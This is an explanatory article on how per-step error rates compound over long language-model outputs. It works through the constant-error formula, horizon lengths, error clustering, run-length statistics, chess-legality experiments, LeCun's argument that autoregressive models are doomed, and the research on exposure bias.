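# How per-step accuracy compounds in next-token models, and what a long run of correct steps shows

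## Next-token prediction and what counts as a correct step

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. It assigns a probability to each piece that could come next, based on everything written so far. A separate rule then picks one piece and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. A reply of a few pages takes thousands of these cycles, so even a small chance of error in each could add up to a large chance of error somewhere in the reply. People disagree about how fast it adds up and about what it means when a model goes a long way without a mistake, partly because they don't define precisely what a step is and when it is correct.

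### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A token is a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are whole words, often with the space attached, while words in other languages are split into smaller parts. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of ten thousand to a few hundred thousand tokens.

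Suppose the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

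The probabilities come from training. The first and longest stage adjusts the network to give high probability to whichever token actually came next in a very large body of text. High probability therefore means "typical", and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that no term in this training objective refers to whether a statement is true. Later stages do push towards correctness in some areas, such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and reward the model for a right one. But a probability of 0.7 on a token is still the probability that the token comes next, and a false sentence can consist entirely of likely tokens.

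### How a decoding rule picks the token

The network outputs only a probability distribution over the next token. A decoding rule then picks one token from that distribution, and several such rules are in use.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Full sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line one unit long, divided into pieces as long as each token's probability. The other common rules change the probabilities before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9, so the set shrinks when one token dominates and grows when many are plausible. Temperature divides the scores by a constant before the softmax; a constant below 1 makes large probabilities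 larger and small ones smaller, without removing any tokens.

On the four-token example the rules give these chances:

| Rule | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Top-p, total 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of lecture notes on text generation, groups most of these decoding methods into one family. Each method chooses a set of accepted tokens, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and samples from the accepted set. Greedy decoding is the case where that set has one token.

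Top-k and top-p sampling cut off the tail of unlikely tokens because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point. Each has a tiny probability, but together they can matter. Aboulalaâ uses a tail with a total probability of 3% as an illustration. With full sampling, the chance of getting through 500 tokens without landing in that tail is 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million. Top-k and top-p remove most of this risk. Greedy decoding removes it too, but the text tends to be bland and often falls into loops, which is why Jurafsky and Martin advise against it for most uses. Users cannot always choose the method, since by 2026 several leading models rejected any sampling settings other than their defaults.

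So per-step accuracy, the probability that a given step is correct, is defined only for a network together with a decoding rule.

### The chain rule

The probability of a whole text follows from the probabilities of its tokens by the chain rule. Write w₁, w₂, … wₙ for the tokens, and read the bar "|" as "given":

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

After "So long and thanks for", the token "all" has probability 0.44. With "all" added to the text, the network computes a new distribution, in which "the" has probability 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

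This product is exact even when the steps are not independent, because each factor is conditioned on all the steps before it. By definition, the probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. Multiplying both sides by the probability of A gives the chain rule for two steps, and repeating this extends it to any length. Williams College's *Lecture Notes* (2023) derive the rule this way and list independence as a separate condition.

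Older language models made a simplifying assumption. A bigram model, for example, assumes that each word depends only on the one before. Jurafsky and Martin use one to give the sentence "I want English food" a probability of 0.000031, which is an approximation because the model ignores most of the context. A modern model conditions on all the preceding text that fits in its context window.

The chain rule also applies to correctness. The probability that all n steps are correct is exactly the probability that step 1 is correct, times the probability that step 2 is correct given that step 1 was, and so on through step n. This product simplifies to the constant-error formula, (1 − e)ⁿ for an error rate e, only if every factor has the same value, which the chain rule does not require.

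### One exact text, or any acceptable text

Two different probabilities go by the name "the probability of the output", and a good deal of confusion comes from swapping them.

The probability of an exact long text, token for token, is nearly always tiny, whatever the quality of the model. Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so almost every text has a probability close to zero. A more realistic count includes only the continuations that are plausible under the model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. If that number were just 2, a typical hundred-token reply would have a probability of about one in 10³⁰. The reply might still be flawless, and running the model again would produce a different one.

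The other quantity is the probability that the output is acceptable, meaning that it meets some standard. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of one response as the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of an acceptable response as the sum of these products over every response that passes a fixed check. This sum can be close to 1 even when every product in it is tiny. It has far too many terms to compute in full, so the paper's program explores the most probable responses first and reports a lower and an upper bound on the sum.

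A chess position shows the gap in a single step. Say the player to move has 30 legal moves, and a model spreads its probability as follows:

- one move gets 20%
- four moves get 10% each
- the other 25 legal moves share 39.9%, about 1.6% each
- everything illegal shares the last 0.1%

Any guess at the model's move in this position will be wrong at least 80% of the time, but the move will be legal 99.9% of the time. If the model makes 40 moves in a game, each from a position like this one, the probability of any particular series of 40 moves is at most 0.2⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁸. The probability that all 40 moves are legal is 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%.

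Real models show the same gap. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) trained a small model from scratch on the move lists of 200,000 games. They then stopped 1,000 other games somewhere between move 51 and move 100, gave the model the square of the piece that moved next, and took its most probable answer for where the piece went. The answer matched the real game 52.0% of the time and was legal 97.7% of the time. If a correct step is any legal move, the model's error rate was 2.3%, whereas counting every mismatch with the real game as an error would put it at 48.0%.

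A chess game record is legal exactly when every move in it is legal, so it can be graded move by move. A token in ordinary prose often can't be graded on its own. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, an answer that begins with "Sydney" can still be correct if it continues "is the usual guess, but the capital is Canberra". Whether the first token was a mistake depends on the tokens that follow, so any per-token accuracy figure for prose depends on how someone decided to grade such cases.

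### What "probabilistic" does and does not imply

A probabilistic language model need not make mistakes at some fixed rate, though people sometimes argue that it must. The network's calculation is deterministic in principle, so the same text gives the same probability distribution over next tokens. (On large commercial systems, small rounding differences can sometimes make even greedy decoding give two different answers to one prompt, as Columbia University notes.) Chance enters when the system samples a token from that distribution, and accuracy depends on how much of the probability falls on wrong tokens. That share can be 10%, 0.1%, or one part in a billion, and probability theory sets no minimum above zero.

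Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so under full sampling every token in the vocabulary has some chance of being picked, and per-step accuracy can approach 100% but not reach it. Decoding that cuts off the low-probability tail can reach 100%. For example, in the position above, greedy decoding always picks the 20% move, which is legal, so its accuracy there is exactly 100%.

Greedy decoding can also lower per-step accuracy, because favouring the model's top choice helps only where that choice is right. If a model puts 40% probability on one illegal move and 2% on each of 30 legal ones, full sampling plays a legal move 60% of the time, while greedy decoding always plays the illegal one.

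A filter outside the network can also force valid output. In grammar-constrained decoding, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists among the standard strategies, software blocks every token that would break a given formal grammar. A chess program could block illegal moves in the same way, so that every move it output was legal. We could learn nothing about the network from that perfect record, because the filter would be what made the moves legal.

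### Chess from a list of moves

Chess is a useful test case because its rules are exact and a program can check any move immediately. Games are also easy to write as text. In the notation common in game records, a game can begin "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", which means that White's pawn went to the square e4, Black's to e5, and White's knight to f3. A language model can play by continuing the text from the moves so far. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, did this with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model built for general text. The prompt started with a header that named two famous players and their ratings, followed by the moves.

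Toshniwal and colleagues used another notation, which gives a move's starting and finishing squares, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. Each square is one token and each move is two. The probability of the move is the probability of "f1" times the probability of "b5" given "f1". A step can mean a token or a move, and a reasonable next token may not produce a valid move. In one of Carlini's games, his colleague castled kingside, which is written "O-O". The model continued with "-O", which changed the colleague's move to "O-O-O", or queenside castling. This was a reasonable continuation of the text, but it didn't give the model a move of its own. Adding a space after the colleague's move fixed the problem.

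A move can also be legal without being good. Carlini opened one game by bringing White's king out on the second move as a joke, and the model answered by bringing out Black's king too. That reply is legal but terrible. The model was trained to predict text that people tend to write, and people tend to play that reply in that situation. From here on, a correct step in chess means a legal move, however weak, and the legal-move rate is the share of proposed moves that are legal.

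To choose a legal chess move, the player has to know whose turn it is, where all the pieces stand, how each kind moves and what blocks its path. A move is also illegal if it leaves the player's own king open to capture. Castling depends on whether the king or rook has moved earlier in the game, and *en passant*, a special pawn capture, is available only on the turn right after the opposing pawn moves two squares.

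None of this appears directly in the move list, which has no picture of the board. A player who has only the list must work out the position by following the moves from the start. This is close to blindfold chess, in which a person hears the moves and keeps the board in mind, and Toshniwal and colleagues named their code "learning-chess-blindfolded". But a model has the complete list at every turn, while a blindfolded human has to remember it. When the researchers limited a model trained on 50,000 games to the latest 50 tokens, its rate of legal answers in the test described above fell from 92.9% to 86.0%.

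If a model has a small chance of making an illegal move at each turn, must a long enough game include one, and must a long proof or computer program contain an error for the same reason? Carlini reported that his model played thousands of moves without an illegal one. Has such a model learned the rules of chess, or habits that seldom break them?

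## How per-step accuracy determines the length of error-free runs

Suppose a model has a 99% chance of making a legal chess move at every turn. The chance that its first two moves are both legal is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and every further move multiplies the figure by 0.99 again. By move 40 the chance of a fully legal game has dropped to 67%. By move 1,000 it is 0.00004, or about one in 23,000. For any error rate e and any number of steps n,

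P(n correct steps in a row) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This is the constant-error formula. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used it to argue that language models are bound to fail at long outputs, and Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names the three assumptions that the argument needs:

- the error rate is the same at every step
- errors are independent, so one error makes another neither more nor less likely
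- nothing later in the output repairs an error

The chance of a clean run, meaning one with no errors at all, is (1 − e)ⁿ, and this doesn't depend on the no-repair assumption. The assumption matters when judging whether the finished output is right, since a proof with a mistake on page 2 and a correction on page 3 can still be a good proof.

Full independence is also a slightly stronger assumption than the formula needs. Each factor in the chain rule already assumes the earlier steps were correct, so the result depends only on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is e at every step, the formula is exact, even if errors become much more likely after the first one.

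That may explain two seemingly conflicting results in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), which tested nine older models on synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps. A constant-rate curve fitted the success rates better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within the long tasks, average per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate. But the average includes steps after an error, and Mittal also found that the models rarely recovered from errors. Early errors that cause later ones would lower the average without changing the odds of an error-free run.

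### What the formula gives

| Accuracy per step (p) | 40 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 0.003% | about 2 in 10⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 67% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 96% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

The figure of 37% appears twice because the chance of an error-free run depends almost entirely on n × e, the expected number of errors. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps and one of 0.1% over 1,000 steps both give one expected error. For small error rates, the chance of an error-free run, (1 − e)ⁿ, is very close to exp(−ne), where exp is the exponential function.

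This also gives a quick way to work out how accurate a model has to be. For a 90% chance of a clean run, the expected number of errors must be about 0.105. Over 1,000 steps that allows an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

### Horizon length

How far can a model go before the chance of a clean run falls to some level s? Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

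Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length and round it up to a whole step. The usual choice of s is 50%. Since ln(0.5) is −0.693 and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, the 50% horizon, or half-length, is about 0.69/e. An error rate of 1% gives a half-length of 69 steps, and 0.1% gives 693.

With e in the denominator, halving the error rate doubles the horizon:

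| Accuracy per step | Error rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 138 steps |
| 99.75% | 0.25% | 277 steps |
| 99.875% | 0.125% | 554 steps |

Each doubling of the length of task a model can finish takes half as many percentage points of accuracy as the one before. Sinha and colleagues point out that on a test of short questions, the last of these gains would appear as an eighth of a point. That would look like stagnation, even though the model can now finish tasks twice as long.

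Requiring a higher chance of an error-free run shortens the horizon a great deal. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calculated this for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. He measured task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine in the required success rate divides the horizon by about ten. A model with a half-length of 693 steps therefore has a 99% horizon of only about 10 steps.

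The formula can also convert a measured horizon into an error rate. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up a number for each word in a list and add the numbers up, all in one reply. GPT-5, a model from 2025, got the total right at least 80% of the time on lists of up to 2,176 words. A constant error rate of about 0.01% per word would produce that result. This rate is inferred from the final totals, so it doesn't count errors that the model made and then corrected.

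The half-length is a median, and the average run is longer. Gordon, Schilling and Waterman (1986), in *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs*, start from the fact that a run of exactly m correct steps before an error has probability (1 − p)pᵐ. To get the average length, add up the chance that the run reaches at least one step, at least two, at least three, and so on:

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

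At 99% accuracy, a model makes an average of 99 correct steps before its first error. The median is lower, about 69, because a few very long runs pull the average up. Since the accuracy is constant, the number of correct steps so far doesn't affect how many more will follow. A model that has just made 99 correct steps will, on average, make another 99 before an error.

### The size of a step

An accuracy figure means little without its unit. If a page has 500 tokens, 99% accuracy per page is an error rate of about 0.002% per token, which is about 500 times lower than the 1% error rate of a model with 99% accuracy per token.

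Regrouping the same steps doesn't change the chance of an error-free run. In the chess notation that writes each move as two tokens, 99.9% accuracy per token is 99.8% per move, so a 40-move game has a 92% chance of being error-free whether we count 80 tokens or 40 moves. That chance can change if changing the unit also changes the model.

Dekel and Fernandez (2024), in *Exploring the Benefits of Tokenization of Discrete Acoustic Units*, trained models to convert written text into phonemes, the units of sound that a speech synthesiser works from. When each step produced one phoneme symbol, the average text took 872 steps and the error rate was 0.097%. They trained another model on larger tokens, made by merging common sequences of phonemes. With these tokens, the average text took 300 steps and the error rate was 0.14%.

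The model with larger tokens is less accurate per step, but it takes about a third as many steps, so the expected number of errors per text falls from 0.85 to 0.42. The constant-error formula gives it a 66% chance of an error-free text, compared with 43% for the model with single phonemes. These percentages are rough, because the formula assumes equal and independent errors, which Dekel and Fernandez call "unrealistic". In their test, the share of words with errors also fell, from 0.83% to 0.46%.

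### When errors cluster

Take 100 steps with an error rate of 1% at each of them, and let the errors depend on one another. Independence gives a 37% chance of a clean run, but the same error rates are compatible with anything from 0 to 99%:

| How the errors fall | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|
| Exactly one error in every output, equally likely at any step | 0% |
| Independent errors | 37% |
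| Ten blocks of ten steps, each block all right or all wrong | 90% |
| One output in 100 wrong at every step, the rest perfect | 99% |

In all four cases, each step is wrong 1% of the time and the average output has one error, but the hazard rates are very different. With exactly one error per output, a model that has got the first 99 steps right is certain to get the last one wrong. In the all-or-nothing case, a model that gets the first step right will get all the others right too.

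The upper limit is 99% because a clean run needs at least a correct first step. The lower limit comes from the union bound, a rule that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. (Adding them counts any overlap more than once, so the sum can only be too high.) The chance of at least one error is therefore at most ne, which means that

P(clean run) ≥ 1 − ne

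That lower limit is zero for 100 steps with a 1% error rate per step. For 1,000 steps at 0.01%, it is 90%, just below the 90.5% given by the constant-error formula. So when the expected number of errors is well below one, dependence between errors can't make error-free runs much rarer than they would be under the formula.

There is some reason to expect errors to cluster. A chess model may make no illegal moves until it loses track of a bishop, then try several with that piece. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues found that models that answer without reasoning first make more errors when their own earlier errors are in the context, a tendency called self-conditioning. Clustering adds errors to outputs that already have one, but if two models have the same average accuracy, the one whose errors cluster will produce more error-free runs.

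### When the error rate changes from step to step

If errors are independent but the error rate varies along the run, the chance of an error-free run is still the product of the accuracies at each step.

If the average error rate stays the same, differences between steps can only lower that product, because numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal. The effect is usually small. With 50 steps at a 0.1% error rate and 50 at 1.9%, the chance of a clean run is 36.5%, compared with 36.6% for 100 steps at 1%. The effect is large only if a few steps are very hard. In the extreme case, the model always fails at one step and never fails at the other 99, so the average error rate is still 1% but no run is clean.

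An error rate that keeps falling is more interesting, because it shows that a permanent possibility of error doesn't make an error inevitable. Suppose that step 1 is always correct and that each later step k has an error rate of 1/k². That is 25% at step 2, 1% at step 10 and 0.01% at step 100, and it never reaches zero. The chance that step k is correct splits into two fractions:

1 − 1/k² = (k − 1)/k × (k + 1)/k

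Multiplying the left-hand fractions from step 2 to step n gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n. Everything cancels except 1/n. The right-hand fractions, 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (n + 1)/n, leave (n + 1)/2. Therefore

P(clean run of n steps) = (n + 1) / 2n

The probability that a run is still error-free is 55% at step 10 and 50.05% at step 1,000. It never falls below 50%, and an endless run has a 50% chance of containing no errors.

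The error rate has to fall fast enough for this to work. If it is 1/k, the chance of a clean run through step n is 1/n, which goes to zero. The expected number of errors grows without limit in this case, because it is the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whereas 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to only about 0.64. For independent errors, as long as no step is certain to fail, an endless clean run has a positive probability exactly when the error rates have a finite sum. Nobody has a reason to think that a language model's errors follow 1/k² in particular. If the hazard rate never drops below some fixed positive level, however small, an error is bound to come eventually.

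### When some runs are harder than others

Error rates can also differ between runs, which has the opposite effect and makes error-free runs more common than the average accuracy would suggest. Suppose half of a model's games start from common openings, where each move is legal with probability 0.999, and half from strange ones, where the probability is 0.9. Then 96% of the 40-move games from common openings have no illegal moves, compared with 1.5% of those from strange openings, which gives 49% overall. Using only the model's average accuracy, 0.9495, would give 0.9495⁴⁰, or 13%.

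When accuracy varies between runs, using the average accuracy always underestimates the chance of an error-free run of more than one step. For n above 1, a graph of pⁿ against p curves upwards, so the average of its heights at two points is greater than its height halfway between them. Jensen's inequality extends this to any mixture of runs, showing that the average of pⁿ is at least as large as the nth power of the average p.

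Real agents show a very large effect of this kind. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The "step" here is a whole attempt at a task. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would pass all 20 attempts on 0.665²⁰, or 0.03%, of the tasks, which is less than one task. It did so on 47.5%, or 241 tasks. On the rest, it passed only about 36% of attempts.

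The drop from 66.5% to 47.5% is much smaller than the constant-error formula predicts, because the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Li and colleagues present it as a steep loss of reliability, which it is for a business that needs every refund to go through.

Mixing can also make a model seem to get more reliable as it goes along. In the chess example, the chance of an illegal move is about 5% at move 1. Among games with no illegal moves in the first 40, the chance of one at the next turn is only 0.25%. The chance falls because nearly all the games from strange openings have dropped out, leaving those from common openings, and not because the model has improved in any of these games.

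The same problem arises with agents when researchers plot success rates against task length. Ord noted in a footnote that averaging over tasks of different difficulty would make the hazard rate appear to fall. The research organisation METR fits an S-shaped curve to such data. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazard rates can produce this entire curve whenever its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own paper, reports 80% horizons that are 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, where a single constant rate would make them 3.1 times shorter. These figures therefore fit a single constant rate poorly, but they could come from tasks that each have their own constant rate.

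Zhao's way to tell the possibilities apart is to run the same task more than once. If a model's accuracy in a given opening is a constant p, the chance of two clean 40-move games from that opening is p⁴⁰ × p⁴⁰ = p⁸⁰, the same as the chance of one clean 80-move game. This holds for every opening, so it also holds for the mixture. In the example, both 40-move games would be clean for 46% of openings, and 46% of single 80-move games would be clean. If repeated games are independent and longer games come from the same mix of openings, a difference between the two figures means that the hazard rate isn't constant within a game.

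### When the model can repair errors

Miranda suggests modeling the effect of repair with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an output that is on track goes off track with probability e, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. Over a long output, moves in the two directions become equally frequent, so the share of time on track times e equals the share off track times r. The chance of being on track therefore settles at r/(r + e).

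With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, the output has a 91% chance of being on track at both step 100 and step 1,000. The chance that it has never left the track by step 1,000 is still only 0.004%. Which number matters depends on the task. A single illegal move makes a finished game record illegal, so the 0.004% matters there. The 91% matters to a programmer who fixes bugs before releasing a program. That figure depends heavily on the recovery rate. If the recovery rate is 0.1%, the output is on track only 9% of the time.

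### Long runs among many attempts

A clean run can be very unlikely on any one attempt and still occur regularly over enough attempts. At 99% per-step accuracy, the chance of a clean run of 1,000 steps is one in 23,000. Over 23,000 attempts, the chance of at least one such run is 63%.

The same thing happens inside one long sequence of steps. Suppose a model makes N moves in total, spread over many games, and we look for its longest run of legal ones. A run of at least m legal moves begins wherever m legal moves follow an illegal one, which has probability (1 − p)pᵐ at any given place. On average there are about N(1 − p)pᵐ such places. The longest run should be near the length at which this number drops to 1:

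longest run ≈ ln(N(1 − p)) / ln(1/p)

The expected length of the longest error-free run in N moves is about the logarithm of N(1 − p) to the base 1/p, where p is the probability that each move is right. For a model that is right 90% of the time and makes 10,000 moves, this is about 66 moves. Any given stretch of 66 moves has only about a one in a thousand chance of being error-free, but 10,000 moves contain many such stretches.

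The mathematics comes from coin tossing. Erdős and Rényi, in *On a New Law of Large Numbers* (1970), proved that for any number c below 1, with probability 1, N tosses of a fair coin contain a run of c × log₂N heads for every N beyond some point. Gordon and colleagues extended the analysis to biased coins and derived the average and spread of the longest run. For the 90% model, their formulas give an average longest run of about 71 moves, with a standard deviation of about 12. The average is higher than 66 because the longest run is occasionally very long. Schilling (1990) gives recursion formulas for the exact distribution.

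The longest run grows only with the logarithm of N, so ten times as many moves would add only about 22 to the 90% model's longest run. The 90% model would need more than 10⁴⁶ moves to produce a run of 1,000 legal moves by luck, while a model with 99% accuracy would need about 2.3 million.

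## The view that compounding errors make long outputs fail

A slide in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture LeCun (2024) gave at Harvard, shows the tree of correct answers inside the tree of all possible token sequences. LeCun argued that each new token has a probability e of taking the output out of the tree of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concluded that next-token language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a series of tweets, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he accepted that training can reduce e but said that it can't eliminate the problem.

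LeCun acknowledged a weak point in his argument, the assumption that errors are independent. He called it "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of his slide with the words "assuming independence of errors". But even without independence, the probability of a fully correct output decays exponentially if the chance of an error at each step, given that all earlier steps were correct, never drops below some fixed positive level.

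### Leaving the set of correct answers

In LeCun's picture, an output that leaves the tree of correct answers can never return. This is true by definition, because a token takes the output out of the tree only if no correct answer begins with the text so far. "Sydney" is therefore not an error in the earlier example about Australia's capital, since the sentence can still end correctly. An illegal move in a chess game record is always fatal in this sense, but hardly any token is fatal in a long piece of reasoning that may include "that's wrong, I'll redo it". So e could be far lower than the rate of ordinary mistakes, though we can't work out how low from the formula. If one token in a million were fatal, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 99.9% of the time.

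LeCun argues that training can't push e that low because there are too many possible prompts. Fridman asked whether all the true statements in the training data might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun replied that developers can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on good answers, for perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the rest form a "long tail" too large to cover. He said people had made models produce nonsense by adding a random string of characters to a prompt, or by translating a few of its words into another language.

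This is a good reason to expect failures on unusual prompts, but it doesn't show that failures become more common as answers get longer. A model that answered 80% of prompts perfectly and the other 20% with nonsense would have a success rate of 80% at any length. Correctness would decay exponentially only if long answers to ordinary prompts led the model into unfamiliar text by themselves.

LeCun's proposed redesign would work out the answer before writing it. A network would score how well a whole candidate answer fits the prompt, and the system would adjust an internal representation of the answer until the score was good. Miranda (2026) points out in *Why Energy-Based Models?* that scoring the whole answer involves no token-by-token commitments in which errors could compound. LeCun would still use an autoregressive decoder, which produces each token from the ones before it, to turn the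 finished answer into text. He objects more to models working out their answer one token at a time than to their writing it down that way.

### How one mistake can lead to many

An example from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, shows how this drift could happen. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The car in the recordings is nearly always in the middle of the lane, so the program has few examples of how to get back from the edge of the road. One small mistake can put it in a situation it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another.

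Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let T be the number of steps and e the learner's average error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. A short argument gives the bound:

1. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would do, so it faces the expert's situations. By the union bound, the chance that it makes a first mistake at any of the T steps is at most Te.
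2. In the worst case, every later step is wrong too. The first mistake therefore leads to at most T wrong steps in total.
3. The expected number of mistakes is at most Te × T, or T²e.

If mistakes didn't cause further mistakes, the expected number of mistakes over T steps with error rate e would be Te. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, that is 0.1 mistakes, compared with an upper limit of 10. Doubling the number of steps doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

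Errors do compound this way in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for one such case. A simple copying task with two symbols leads to the same formula. The correct output is the same symbol at every step, and the learner repeats its own last symbol, except that it switches to the other symbol with probability e. After switching to the wrong symbol, it keeps repeating it until it switches back. When e is 0.1%, the learner writes an average of 4.7 wrong symbols in 100 steps.

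This version of the argument is stronger than LeCun's formula in one respect, because it doesn't assume that errors are independent. The T² result limits how bad an output can get after the first mistake, but it doesn't imply that error-free runs are any rarer. The limit comes from assuming that the learner never recovers.

Ross and colleagues also showed how to avoid the quadratic growth. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these examples along with the earlier ones. This cycle repeats. If e is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, mistakes add at most uTe to the total cost, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. When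 a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²e.

### Exposure bias

The first stage of training a language model is imitation learning without corrections. The model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes an example from a commenter, Razied. While analysing a chess game, ChatGPT writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't make this kind of mistake, so the model has few examples of how to recover from it. It continues as if the statement were true, and its moves stop making sense. Razied thought that fixing this would take a dataset, many times larger than the internet, of model mistakes followed by human corrections. The post replies that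 a model might only need to learn how to correct small deviations before they grow.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured the effect in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). They gave it the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages and let it continue each one, up to a length of 512 tokens. Because the true distribution of human text is unknown, they approximated it with a copy of GPT-2 trained further on the same collection. They defined error as the average log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the next token, not as whether a token was wrong.

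Errors in GPT-2 led to more errors, and the total grew faster than the length of the text, at a rate Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic. The increase was still modest. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than it would have without accumulation, and full sampling produced 39% more. In the worst case, the T² limit would allow an excess of tens of thousands of per cent over several hundred tokens.

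### When next-token training amplifies errors

Exposure bias doesn't have to make long outputs worse. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that its effect depends largely on whether the network could, with the right parameters, exactly represent the true distribution of the training text.

If the model can represent the true distribution of texts, next-token training can avoid compounding errors. By the chain rule, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text, so training on next tokens also fits whole texts. As the number of training texts grows, the gap between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one shrinks, and the guaranteed limit on this gap doesn't get worse for longer texts. In effect, the error per token is lower when the texts are longer,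 which is possible because longer texts contain more tokens to learn from.

If the network can't represent the true distribution, next-token training can go wrong even with unlimited data. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where some parameter setting would keep the model close to the true distribution over the whole length, but training produces a different model. The squared distance between the trained model's distribution and the true one grows in proportion to the length, until it reaches a ceiling. They prove that any training method that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. Another method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical.

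No real network is likely to represent all human writing exactly, so the second case is more realistic, and it gives LeCun's side a theoretical basis. But these are worst cases, so they don't show how much errors amplify in ordinary text.

### Drift away from human text

A comment on the LessWrong post tries to show that drift is unavoidable, using information theory. Write p for the distribution of human text and q for the model's, and ask how probable each kind of text is under p. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−nH(p)). Here H(p) is the entropy of human text, which is the average of −log p per token. For a typical text from the model, the probability under p is about exp(−n(D + H(q))), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average per token of log(q/p) in text that the model writes. The model's text is therefore less probable than human text by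 a factor of

exp(−nτ), where τ = D + H(q) − H(p)

If τ is 0.01, a typical 1,000-token model text is about 22,000 times less probable under the human distribution than a typical human text.

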